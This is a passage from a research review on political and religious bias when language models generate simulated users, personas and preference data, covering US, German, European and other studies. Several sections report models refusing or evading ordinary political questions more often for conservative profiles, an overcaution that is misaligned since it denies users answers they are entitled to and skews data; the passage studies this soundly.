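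The most important change for political data is to start from views that people have expressed. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a large international values survey. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do and left out those about personal habits or how the world is. A model used a respondent's demographic profile and answers to write a realistic dilemma, a reply that fitted the answers and a reply that took a contrasting position. A second prompt expanded both replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer. This produced about 500,000 pairs.

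This removes two ways for a political lean to enter the data. The model no longer chooses the respondents' opinions, and its default answer no longer serves as the rejected one. Agarwal and colleagues also picked one of three generators at random for each task, to dilute any one model's quirks. But if safety tuning has given all three the same lean, mixing them won't remove it.

Their tests show that the differences of opinion in the survey remain in the generated data. A simple classifier choosing among five countries could identify a respondent's country 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the generated pairs, compared with 20% by guessing. The pattern of opinion within countries was also preserved. However, a generator that softened everyone's views in the same proportion could pass both tests, because people would still differ from one another in the same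 pattern.

Real survey answers also produced better training data than invented personas. Agarwal and colleagues ran the same procedure for India with personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of generated descriptions. Training a small Llama model on those pairs reduced its distance from a published profile of Indian values by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same number of pairs built from survey answers.

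Averaged across five countries, the trained models moved closer to the national profiles on seven of nine cultural dimensions. They moved further away on humane orientation, which concerns how much a society encourages kindness and generosity, and barely moved on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that matching some countries on gender equality would require answers that safety norms discourage, such as support for giving men more right to a job than women. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show which step produced these results. The generators might have softened the answers, the Llama model's own safety tuning might have limited what it learned, or the GPT-5 Mini judge might have scored the answers wrongly.

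### Letting a model write the life story

Most developers do not have a detailed survey of the people they want to simulate, so they start with a few facts about each person and use a model to generate the rest. Collections of such personas have grown from small handwritten sets to millions or billions of profiles, according to *PersonaEval* (2026). The extra detail makes the people seem more real, but it also means the generator can determine more of their beliefs.

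Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured the effect of having the generator write more of the profile. They sampled 1,000 people per American state from census statistics and built four kinds of persona from them.

| Type of persona | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state | Census statistics |
| Objective tabular | Adds facts such as income, education and occupation | Model, choosing mostly from fixed categories |
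| Subjective tabular | Adds ideology, party, religion, personality and pastimes | Model, partly in its own words |
| Descriptive | A free-form portrait consistent with the census facts | Model, in its own words |

The subjective personas follow PERSONA's template. Six open models wrote about a million personas in all: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Athene, Nemotron, Mixtral and a Qwen model. A model then received each persona and chose a candidate in a presidential election. Its instructions were to be faithful to the persona and to avoid "overly politically correct views". Li and colleagues tried several wordings and found that the choice made little difference.

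In the 2024 simulation, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes. Personas with only census data came closest to the real result. The simulated electorate moved left as the model wrote more of each profile, and with the descriptive personas the Democratic candidate won every state, although Donald Trump won 31 states in the real election.

The drift also appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, although the models' training data probably included those results. To test whether it depended on one model, Li and colleagues had the models vote on one another's personas, and the bias appeared throughout. The one exception they found was Yi-34B, a Chinese chat model, which leaned substantially to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election.

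The effect extended beyond elections. As personas included more generated detail, they increasingly chose an expensive green car over a cheaper conventional one, the humanities over science and engineering as the more valuable degree, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the results show which way the choices shifted but not whether they were wrong. They did have human answers to 500 questions from American opinion surveys, and how closely the personas' answers matched the public's also varied with the type of persona.

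Li and colleagues analysed the language of the profiles to look for a cause of the skewed votes. The more the model wrote, the more positive and subjective the text became. Words such as "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely missing. They argue that this positive tone helps to explain the skew.

The cheerfulness of the personas is well documented, but the evidence linking it to the votes is weaker. Pride, family and community are not particularly left-wing themes, and many conservatives would describe their lives that way. The descriptive personas also didn't have to name a party. The generator may have written people who sound like Democrats, or the voting model may have treated any warm, detailed portrait as a sign that the person was a Democrat. Having the models vote on one another's personas makes a bias specific to one voting model a less likely explanation,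 but it can't rule out a bias they all share. A cleaner experiment would give the voting models life stories written by real Republicans and Democrats. If the models still voted Democratic too often, much of the problem would be in how they interpret the stories.

Either explanation is a problem for preference data, because the same persona later guides both the rewriting of answers and the choice between them. A mistake in the life story therefore affects every pair recorded for that person. One proposed remedy is to have base models write the stories.

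### Who appears when the model can choose

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had five models invent a person, including the person's politics, to match each of 826 completed personality questionnaires. The models received no demographic facts. The researchers repeated this ten times. The table shows the average percentage of personas in each political category.

| Model | Conservative | Centrist | Progressive | Other |
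|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 64.5 | 34.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 75.1 | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6 | 90.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.6 | 1.9 | 65.4 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 37.2 | 9.5 |

The three models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never generated a conservative persona. A developer who let GPT-4o choose would get about one conservative in 800 personas. Religion was also lopsided, with 99.9% of Claude's personas agnostic and 61% of the larger Llama model's Christian. Amidei and colleagues found no Muslims or Jews among any model's personas.

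The Llama 3.1 70B row does not easily fit a simple account of biased models, because the model invented more conservatives than progressives here, while its portraits in Li and colleagues' study produced a Democratic sweep. The two studies gave it different information and measured different things, a vote in one and a label in the other. Counting the labels in a persona collection is not enough to show that it is balanced, since a model can evidently write "conservative" on a profile often enough and still produce life stories that lead to Democratic votes.

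Amidei and colleagues also changed the questionnaires to give everyone the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. All five models then stopped producing conservative personas. GPT-4o made 98% of the new personas progressive and 94% of them LGBTQ+. Amidei and colleagues cite earlier research that links the trait to liberal views, but they know of none that links it to sexual orientation. Because the trait is unflattering, favouritism toward progressives does not explain the association. The result also shows that a detail that seems unpolitical can determine a persona's politics, which matters for any pipeline that assigns personality scores before a model fills in the ideology.

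The questionnaires themselves came from GPT-4o playing young adults. The percentages can therefore show what the models assume, but not how accurate those assumptions are for any real population with the same personalities.

Researchers rarely look for such problems. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 that used personas with language models, including PERSONA. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43% aimed at an unspecified "general population". The personas' attributes included political views in 16 studies and religion in 12. The studies also commonly did not compare a model's performance across social groups, so a generator that simulated one party well and the other badly could go unnoticed.

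### Building users out of reward models

A developer can avoid personas altogether. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them all with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a weighted mix of these reward models. The score that user i gives to answer y on prompt x is

$$R^{(i)}(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^{(i)}\,R_b(x,y)$$

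where the weights w are never negative and add up to 1, as in PAL. But PAL learns its shared parts from users' choices, while PersonalLLM takes them ready-made from other developers. A setting controls how the software draws the weights. At one extreme, nearly every user copies a single reward model. At the other, everyone has much the same even mix.

PersonalLLM's users disagree with each other far more than prompted personas do. Zollo and colleagues compared them with a reward model that scored answers on behalf of 500 personas from PersonaHub. One answer won a majority of the personas' votes on close to 90% of the prompts, but a majority of the users' votes on only about half.

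But simulated users can differ only where the reward models' scores differ. If those scores favor different tones and lengths but the same side on religion, the users' preferences will too. Suppose all ten reward models score a secular answer about grief at least one point above a religious one. Every weighted average of their scores then does the same, so no user prefers the religious answer, whether the simulation draws a thousand users or a million.

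Zollo and colleagues compared the opinions of their simulated population with American survey answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The population matched Democrats (0.834) slightly better than Republicans (0.812), and it matched both parties better than several older language models did. Because the comparison uses one mixed population, it doesn't test whether any set of weights produces a convincing Republican. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users faithfully imitate people.

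The answers also limit what a simulated user can choose, because all eight come from chat models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. A simulated user whose weights favoured a blunt argument for less immigration could choose it only if one of those models had written it.

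## When a model speaks for a partisan, whose views are refused, softened or exaggerated?

A developer can ask a generator to speak for each persona in a balanced set, but the generator may decline, give a milder or different view, or produce a caricature. Researchers have found all of these errors, and where they compared liberals with conservatives, they mostly found larger errors for conservatives. Short personas can make conservatives sound more moderate, while detailed ones tend to make partisans on both sides sound more extreme than real people.

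### Refusals

*Framing the Narrative* gives refusal rates for 11 models. The researchers combined three political labels with ten races, three genders, six ages and five levels of education to make 2,700 short profiles. They placed each profile before up to 116 questions based on national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. The questions covered subjects such as abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza. The model had to answer each one on a five-point scale.

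Two models from Meta and one from Anthropic refused often enough to show a clear political gap. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused on the first attempt.

| Model | Conservative profiles | Neutral profiles | Liberal profiles | All profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6 | 33.3 | 21.2 | 29.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 16.2 | 17.9 |

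The other models refused much less. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. Each model's rate varied by less than five percentage points across political labels. Six openly downloadable models refused less than 1% of the time.

The gap between refusal rates for liberal and conservative users arises differently in each of the three models. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so its gap comes mostly from refusing liberals less. Haiku refused both political groups more often than neutral users, liberals by 4.3 points and conservatives by 13.6 points. Llama 4 Scout's refusal rate for neutral users was nearer the midpoint of its rates for liberals and conservatives.

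Refusal rates also varied with the profile's race. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of prompts with an Indigenous profile and 25% of those with a mixed-race one, a wider gap than the one between conservatives and liberals. Llama 4 Scout and Haiku refused White profiles most. Refusal rates varied even more by topic. Haiku refused 72% of questions about abortion and 4.5% of those about Gaza, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of the Gaza questions. Both Llama models refused conservatives more often than liberals on every topic, so no single issue explains that gap.

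Refusal counts can also miss evasion. Even after up to five retries, Gemini gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts with profiles. Most of its other replies gave an overview of the issue without choosing a rating. This left 47% of the answers missing for conservative profiles and 37% for liberal ones. A developer collecting ratings would notice the gaps, but one collecting written opinions might keep the overviews and end up with a dataset containing many conservatives with no firm view.

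If a generator playing simulated users refused at the rates in the table and the developer discarded the refusals, equal numbers of conservative and liberal personas would yield 20% more liberal answers than conservative ones with Llama 3.1 8B, and about 12% more with Llama 4 Scout or Haiku. Retries would recover part of the loss, as they raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of usable answers from about 70% to 83%. Adding conservative personas could make up the remaining shortfall in numbers, but could not recover the particular opinions the model had declined to voice.

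However, the prompts in this study described the person asking the question and didn't ask the models to play anyone, although an appendix to the paper refers to simulated personas. A typical prompt began "I am a Black man in my 40s", added that the speaker was conservative, and then asked whether "you" favour giving military assistance to Israel. If we read the prompts literally, Haiku declined to answer a conservative user's question about abortion, rather than declining to speak as a conservative. Some models may have taken the first-person opening as a character to continue, and the results can't show whether they did. The figures are good evidence that some safety-trained models treat conservative users differently, but only weak evidence of how they would treat conservative personas.

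When models received explicit roles, they almost never refused. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave five models a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The prompt told each model to play a member of one of three groups from the Pew Research Center's 2021 classification of Americans: the Outsider Left, the centrist Stressed Sideliners, or the Faith and Flag Conservatives. Each model then wrote opinions on invented news items about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy.

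Fu and colleagues pooled refusals across the three roles. When the prompt gave only the role, the highest refusal rate was 0.37%, for OpenAI's o4-mini. Even if all of those refusals came from the conservative role, that role's rate would be only 1.1%. When the prompt also described the person asking, Mistral Small refused between 4.1% and 4.9% of the time, while the other four models stayed below 0.5%. Mistral's pooled figure could hide a difference between the political roles.

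These low rates fit the 1.2% that Bućan and colleagues found in their small pilot. Refusal is therefore probably a minor source of skew when a generator has a clear role and discusses ordinary policy. But the two larger studies differ in more than role-play. Fu and colleagues used different models and concentrated on economic and foreign policy, whereas abortion drew the most refusals from Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. A fairer comparison would have those two models play conservatives and liberals discussing abortion.

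### Taking the persona's side

A generator that doesn't refuse a persona may still express opinions the persona doesn't hold. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested this with seven models, all long since replaced by newer ones. Each persona combined a group with an opinion, such as a liberal who supports a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. The opinions came from Pew survey questions that strongly divided the groups. The models wrote 50 statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged which of two opposing opinions each statement supported. Its judgments agreed well with those of human raters (kappa = 0.81).

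Liu and colleagues defined steerability as the share of statements that supported the persona's opinion. It averaged 81.1% for models trained only on example replies, 87.8% for models that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, and 90.3% for models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a separate reward model. Preference training therefore seemed to help models speak for everyone, though the models trained by reinforcement learning improved most on opinions associated with liberals and with women. Conservatives gained less than liberals did.

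This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. The models trained by reinforcement learning were Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The others came from the Tulu 2 family, which started from the same base models but used different training data, so some of the difference between liberal and conservative opinions could come from the data.

The scoring also can't detect softening, because it records only which side a statement supports. "Gun owners have some reasonable concerns" and "the government has no right to touch my guns" would both count as supporting gun rights.

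Fu and colleagues measured both the direction and the strength of each text's political slant by having three models rate it from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). In three of the five models in the role-play experiment, the assigned role influenced the text's politics more than any other factor the researchers varied, accounting for 21% to 25% of the variation. In the other two, a description of the person asking mattered about as much as the role, or more. So the models did adopt the roles, but a simulated conservative's opinion also depended on how the person asking was described.

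A possible sign of softening on the right comes from a separate experiment in which 13 models had no role and were told only the user's Pew group. Six models shifted 1.2 to 4.0 points less to the right for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the most right-wing of the nine groups, than for the neighbouring Committed Conservatives. The researchers read the replies and found that these six models had begun to analyse the group from outside instead of adopting its point of view.

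That behaviour would make a poor simulation of religious conservatives. But these models were answering users, as in *Framing the Narrative*, and the experiment had no answers from real members of either group. Faith and Flag Conservatives may not be to the right of Committed Conservatives on every question about energy or technology.

A highly steerable model can also produce less varied statements. Liu and colleagues measured how much two statements generated for the same persona differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The average was 0.52 to 0.54 for the models trained only on examples, 0.35 to 0.42 for the Llama chat models, and 0.19 for GPT-3.5, the most steerable model. A hundred simulated conservatives from such a model might all take the expected position and give nearly the same argument for it, while real conservatives would give many. These averages cover all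 personas, so they are evidence of reduced variety but not of a political asymmetry.

### Real and simulated replies to the same posts

Nudo and colleagues had a better human reference, because each simulated user replied to the same posts on X that a real user had answered during the 2024 American election campaign. They tested a larger and a smaller model each from Google (Gemini and Gemma), Mistral and DeepSeek. One prompt gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with examples of what the numbers meant. The other gave the user's name, biography and 30 past posts.

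Real partisans don't defend their party in every reply, so a faithful simulation should be neutral about as often as they are. The researchers measured how consistently real and simulated users took their own side. When given only the number, most models simulated Republicans who were less consistent than real ones. The larger Gemini and Mistral models were the exceptions. Results for simulated Democrats varied from model to model.

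This is fairly direct evidence that short personas mute Republicans more, but it depends on the classifier's definition of neutral. The classifier labeled a reply neutral unless it explicitly supported a party or its candidates. An angry complaint about the border that named no politician could therefore count as neutral, so the label is a better measure of partisanship than of mildness.

Hostility followed a similar pattern. About 5% of real replies were toxic by a standard automatic measure. Models given only the user's political leaning wrote few toxic replies. When the prompt included the user's past posts, their replies were toxic more often, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. Nearly all the models tended to write replies more toxic than the typical post among the 30 they had seen from the user, and replies from Google's models often matched or exceeded the most toxic of the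 30.

The simulated users also overused their party's symbols. About 4% of real replies contained a hashtag and 13% contained an emoji, but Mistral used them in more than 49% of its replies. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 up to 10 to 15 times as often. Preference data built on these simulated users would suggest that partisans want an assistant that uses slogans.

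Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The models overused hashtags slightly more in Republican posts, but the rainbow emoji, one of the paper's most striking examples, is a Democratic marker. The paper gives few figures that compare the two parties directly. It leaves little doubt that the models exaggerated both sides when they were given past posts, but the claim that they exaggerated Republicans more, while plausible, needs better numbers.

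### Opinions that fit together too well

Real people often disagree with their own side. In the Pew data that Liu and colleagues used, 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most closely associated with the other side. A simulated public can have accurate averages and still leave out people with these mixed views.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested how closely simulated opinions fit together. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, on 52 questions about attitudes. One measure was the share of variation in the answers that a single underlying dimension could explain. This share would be about 2% if the answers were completely unrelated and 100% if one answer determined all the others.

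The opinions of the models' personas were much more tightly connected than those of real people. Demographic traits also explained far more of these connections, which suggests that the models inferred a whole set of opinions from facts such as age, race or education. The models overstated the main dimension of disagreement and lost the weaker ones. Representing someone who is left-wing on welfare and traditional on family life, for instance, takes more than one dimension. The result fits the inflated correlations between unrelated subjects in *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, but it describes the simulated public as a whole, so it doesn't show which party the models distort more.

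Writing the unusual opinion into the persona only partly solves this problem, as an experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. They tested some personas with an opinion that is less common in their group, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. Steerability was 9.7 points lower for these personas than for typical ones. The gap was widest in politics, where steerability fell from 92.5% to 75.9%. GPT-3.5 supported the assigned opinion essentially every time for politically typical personas and 83.5% of the time for atypical ones.

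When the models failed, they sometimes gave the group's usual opinion even though the prompt stated the opposite one. This is a different error from substituting the generator's default position. Suppose a left-leaning generator is given the persona of a conservative who supports a path to citizenship. The persona would keep that view if the generator fell back on its default, but would turn against immigration if it fell back on the stereotype. Stereotyping makes unusual conservatives more conservative and unusual liberals more liberal, so it need not favour either party, but it removes people whose views fall between the two. Bućan and colleagues' newer models had similar trouble with left-wing traditionalists and right-wing progressives.

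### Moral judgements

Two studies compared simulated liberals and conservatives with real ones on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how far they agree with statements about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In earlier surveys, liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave more weight than liberals did to the other three.

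Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, found that simulated conservatives matched their real counterparts worst. Each persona was a single line, such as "You are a politically and ethically Conservative." Openly downloadable models, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral, answered a questionnaire 50 times for each persona. The average squared difference between the models' scores and those of real people in the same political group was 0.665 for liberals and 0.972 for conservatives. On the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 5, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.8 and 1.0 points.

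Squaring a difference removes its sign, so the score doesn't show whether the simulated conservatives were too mild or too extreme. The prompt may also have distorted the scores. Münker's example prompt defines 0 as strong disagreement but tells the model to reply with a number from 1 to 5. A model that followed this instruction could never record strong disagreement. This would affect any persona that rejects a statement outright, and it doesn't obviously explain why the simulated conservatives scored worse.

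*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) compared a political label with a fuller biography as ways to have models simulate people's answers. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek model and a version of the open model Vicuna with few safety restrictions. The table shows how far the simulated answers were from those of real people. Each number is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A value of 0 means the averages match, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

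| Moral concern | Liberal, label | Liberal, biography | Conservative, label | Conservative, biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Fairness | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Authority | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 2.64 |
| Purity | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 2.30 |

When given only a political label, the models matched real liberals better than real conservatives on every moral concern. Biographies brought the simulated conservatives closer to real ones on care and fairness, but made them value authority and purity far more than real conservatives do. The gap on authority was about 1.4 points on a six-point scale. The liberal personas showed no comparable exaggeration.

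Some of that difference may come from comparing the personas with the wrong people. The human answers came from a 2009 study of volunteers whose median age was 32, and only 500 of them were conservatives. The biographies combined traits that Pew had found common among conservatives. One persona, for example, was a 61-year-old Protestant who owned a struggling hardware store in small-town Iowa. Real people like him may care more about authority than the young conservatives who volunteered for an online study. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but a fair test would give the questionnaire to people who fit the biographies.

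Without a persona, the models' answers were closer to those of real liberals on care and fairness, and closer to those of real conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. One would expect this pattern from a model that agrees with almost everything, and the models did agree more than people with statements of every kind. The conservative label changed their answers very little, so a developer who saw only the high scores for authority and purity might wrongly conclude that the label had produced a convincing conservative.

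### When each error appears

In Nudo and colleagues' study, models muted partisans' views when given less detail about them and exaggerated those views when given more. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' biographies also produced exaggerated conservatives. But Li and colleagues, who had models write the biographies, found that more detail moved simulated voters to the left. The content of the detail therefore matters as well as the amount. Nudo and colleagues took their 30 posts from a dataset about the election, and they acknowledge that users' other posts might have changed the results. Someone who mostly posts about football would look preoccupied with politics if the model saw only their posts about Trump. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues chose traits associated with conservatives, while Li and colleagues' models tended to write cheerful portraits of community life.

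The opinions a model chooses in a test may be a poor guide to what it will write. Liu and colleagues recorded which of two opinions each model chose when it answered a survey question without a persona, and which one it expressed more reliably when writing for personas. The two matched 51.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In *Framing the Narrative*, seven open models answered political questions both by choosing an option and by writing a response. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.58, and the answers fell on the same side of the issue 70.6% of the time. Slogans and insults appear only in written responses, but a multiple-choice test can still reveal exaggerated opinions, as the moral questionnaire did.

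The wording of a question can also change the apparent politics of the respondent. *Framing the Narrative* replaced one side's terms, such as "undocumented migrants", with the other side's, such as "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side that a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. These tests used no personas. If a developer lets simulated conservatives and liberals ask questions in their own words, some of the difference between their answers will come from the vocabulary rather than the persona, which could make a weak persona look effective.

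Newer models are not consistently better or worse than older ones. Llama 4 Scout refused about a quarter as often as the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but it refused conservatives 4.4 times as often as liberals, compared with 1.6 times for the older model. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are easier to compare because both have 27 billion parameters. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users grew from about 1.11 points with Gemma 2 to 1.47 points with Gemma 3, on a five-point scale. Gemma 3 followed political labels more strongly, which would reduce softening in some personas and increase exaggeration in others.

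The evidence that conservatives fare worse than liberals when simulated partisans are compared with real ones comes mainly from older models. Nudo, Münker, Smith-Vaniz and their colleagues made this comparison, but with models from around the start of 2025 or earlier. Fu and colleagues and *Framing the Narrative* tested several 2026 models but didn't compare each political group with its real members. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-6 Sol with real people, but not separately by politics. A developer using a current model therefore can't yet tell from published results whether its simulated conservatives will be too mild or too extreme.

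## Does the same happen to religious positions and to politics outside the United States?

Most of the evidence so far concerns American liberals and conservatives, and two explanations fit it about equally well. Generators may shift simulated users toward their own default positions, or they may tone down whatever sounds right-wing or religious. Both explanations predict similar errors in the United States, because most models' defaults lean left. Telling them apart requires evidence from countries where ordinary opinion differs from those defaults in other ways.

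### Majorities that would be minorities in America

Muting a conservative view misrepresents one side of a divided country in the United States, but elsewhere it can misrepresent the typical citizen. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, agreed that immigration strengthens cultural diversity, while only 19% of Iraqis agreed and 72% disagreed. If a generator's default answer were always to agree, and it gave that answer half the time when simulating Iraqis, the substitution formula implies that about 60% of the simulated Iraqis would agree, reversing the real majority.

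The secular answer can also be the majority view. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the survey data that *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used as its human reference, 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1 and 39% of Americans chose 10. A generator that always answered 6 would understate how important God is to many Americans and overstate it for most Chinese people.

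Other American associations also fail abroad, such as the one between older age and economic conservatism. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, report that Singaporeans over 65 most often said that taxing the rich to help the poor is essential to democracy, while those aged 25 to 34 most often chose the middle of the scale. A generator that applied the American association would misrepresent both groups.

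### German voters and European elections

In *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025) studied how 14 small open models link personas to German parties. The models were the base and tuned versions of seven models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each persona listed a person's age, gender, education, income, employment, left-right position and part of Germany, and ended with "I vote for the party ...".

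Ball and colleagues did not count the models' written answers. They located parts of each network that make it more likely to name a particular party, then measured how strongly each persona activated them. This gave every group of personas an implied vote share p for each of six parties. They compared its spread with a survey of real voters in the 2021 election, using normalized entropy:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_{n=1}^{6} p_n \log_2 p_n}{\log_2 6}$$

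H is 0 if everyone votes for one party and 1 if the six parties tie. Among real voters grouped by left-right position, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. For the tuned Qwen2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 whatever the persona, which is close to a six-way tie. For most of the other models, H also varied little between groups. So the personas had weak effects in these models, on the right and left alike.

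The base and tuned versions did differ on parties of the right. Most base models leaned toward the AfD, a right-wing populist party. The tuned versions shifted mainly toward the centre-right CDU, and also toward parties further left. This shift fits poorly on a single left-right scale, because the populist right lost support while mainstream conservatives gained it. The AfD won only about 10% of the vote in 2021, so some of the shift may have corrected the base models' exaggeration of its support. But a base model, Qwen2.5 7B, matched the real result most closely. The vote shares are averages over all personas, so they don't show whether right-wing personas in particular moved away from the AfD.

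*LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (Ricciuti, 2025) tested larger commercial models released between August 2024 and February 2025. Ricciuti asked each model, without assigning it a persona, to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing politician in ten countries, 100 times per country. The table shows left-wing votes, right-wing votes and refusals for two of the models in five of the countries.

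| Candidates (left, right) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: Scholz, Merz | 96, 3, 1 | 86, 0, 14 |
| France: Mélenchon, Le Pen | 6, 0, 94 | 21, 0, 79 |
| Italy: Schlein, Meloni | 21, 70, 9 | 71, 0, 29 |
| Poland: Czarzasty, Kaczyński | 57, 2, 41 | 7, 0, 93 |
| Romania: Ciolacu, Cîțu | 100, 0, 0 | 62, 0, 38 |

The other two models, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash, never refused. They favoured the left in most countries and showed no clear preference in the rest. All four models overwhelmingly chose Olaf Scholz over Friedrich Merz, a mainstream conservative, so the lean is not just an aversion to the far right. Claude's preference for Giorgia Meloni is the one clear exception, and it suggests that a model's default depends on the particular candidates as well as their political side.

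Refusals followed no obvious political rule. Claude usually declined to make the French choice but almost never declined the German or Spanish one, although the Spanish choice also included a radical-right leader, Santiago Abascal. A developer who applied one refusal rate to all of Europe would badly misjudge how much data is missing for any one country.

Ricciuti also told the models to impersonate a "very stupid and ignorant" person, and Claude then chose the right-wing candidate most of the time in nine of the ten countries. Amidei and colleagues found that another unflattering trait, psychoticism, made invented personas progressive instead. Models evidently associate particular flaws with particular politics, and a generator could do the same when a persona's description includes poor schooling or a low test score.

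### Religion, gender roles and authority

Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three small open models from different countries on the question about God: Google's Gemma 3 12B, the Polish Bielik 11B and the Chinese Qwen3 4B. Each model answered 100 times for each of 63 personas, which combined country, sex, age and education. The table shows the average distance between simulated and real answers, converted to points on the ten-point scale. This distance is how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to reproduce the real spread.

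| Generator | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Slovaks stood in for Poles, whom that wave of the survey did not cover. None of the generators did best on its home country, and Qwen made its largest errors on Chinese personas. It mostly answered 7 or 8 for them, while real Chinese people mostly answered 1 or 2. Bielik's answers for Americans were too low. When it played American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 90% of its answers were 5, while 37% of the real men chose 10.

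Qwen's result is hard to explain if models always push personas in a secular direction. It makes sense if Qwen has a fairly religious default that the word "Chinese" barely shifts, but Czolgowski and Iyasele did not test this by asking the question without a persona. Their account of Gemma is less reliable. They say it answered 7 for almost everyone, but the Chinese average was 2.8, so answers of 7 would give an error above 4 points, not 1.8.

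Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, found errors in both directions on gender roles. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Qwen3 235B play 100 real respondents to the World Values Survey and answer 16 questions on gender, politics and religion. One respondent, a man born in the 1970s, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. His simulated counterpart strongly disagreed, saying he valued education equally for both, which looks like substitution. The error ran the other way for a Protestant woman with little schooling, who agreed that being a housewife is as fulfilling as paid work and whose simulated counterpart strongly agreed. These are single cases, and the models' overall accuracy was poor, with 29% to 42% of answers exactly right depending on the model, topic and method.

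Yu and colleagues also had the models write opinions from the viewpoint of people with each demographic trait. On half of the questions, the opinions were on the same side whatever the trait. The opinions varied on all the religious questions, 60% of the gender questions and only 15% of the political questions. For example, the models wrote opinions supporting the government's right to use video surveillance in public places for every group.

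A sample answer from Tan and colleagues shows the same tendency. They had GPT-4.1 play a Buddhist woman from Singapore and asked whether the government should be allowed to collect information about people without their knowledge. Real Buddhist women most often answered that it definitely should not. The simulated woman said that security might sometimes require it and called for a balance. The softened view here was distrust of the state, which few would call conservative in Singapore.

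### Sanitization or ignorance?

A generator may misrepresent devout Muslims because safety tuning makes it less likely to express their views, or because its training data contains little writing by people like them. A lack of data should cause errors on all kinds of questions, including neutral ones about trust in neighbours, while safety tuning should add errors only on sensitive questions. So the useful measure for each group is the error on sensitive questions minus the error on neutral ones. If this difference is larger for Muslims than for Christians, a general lack of data about Muslim life can't explain it.

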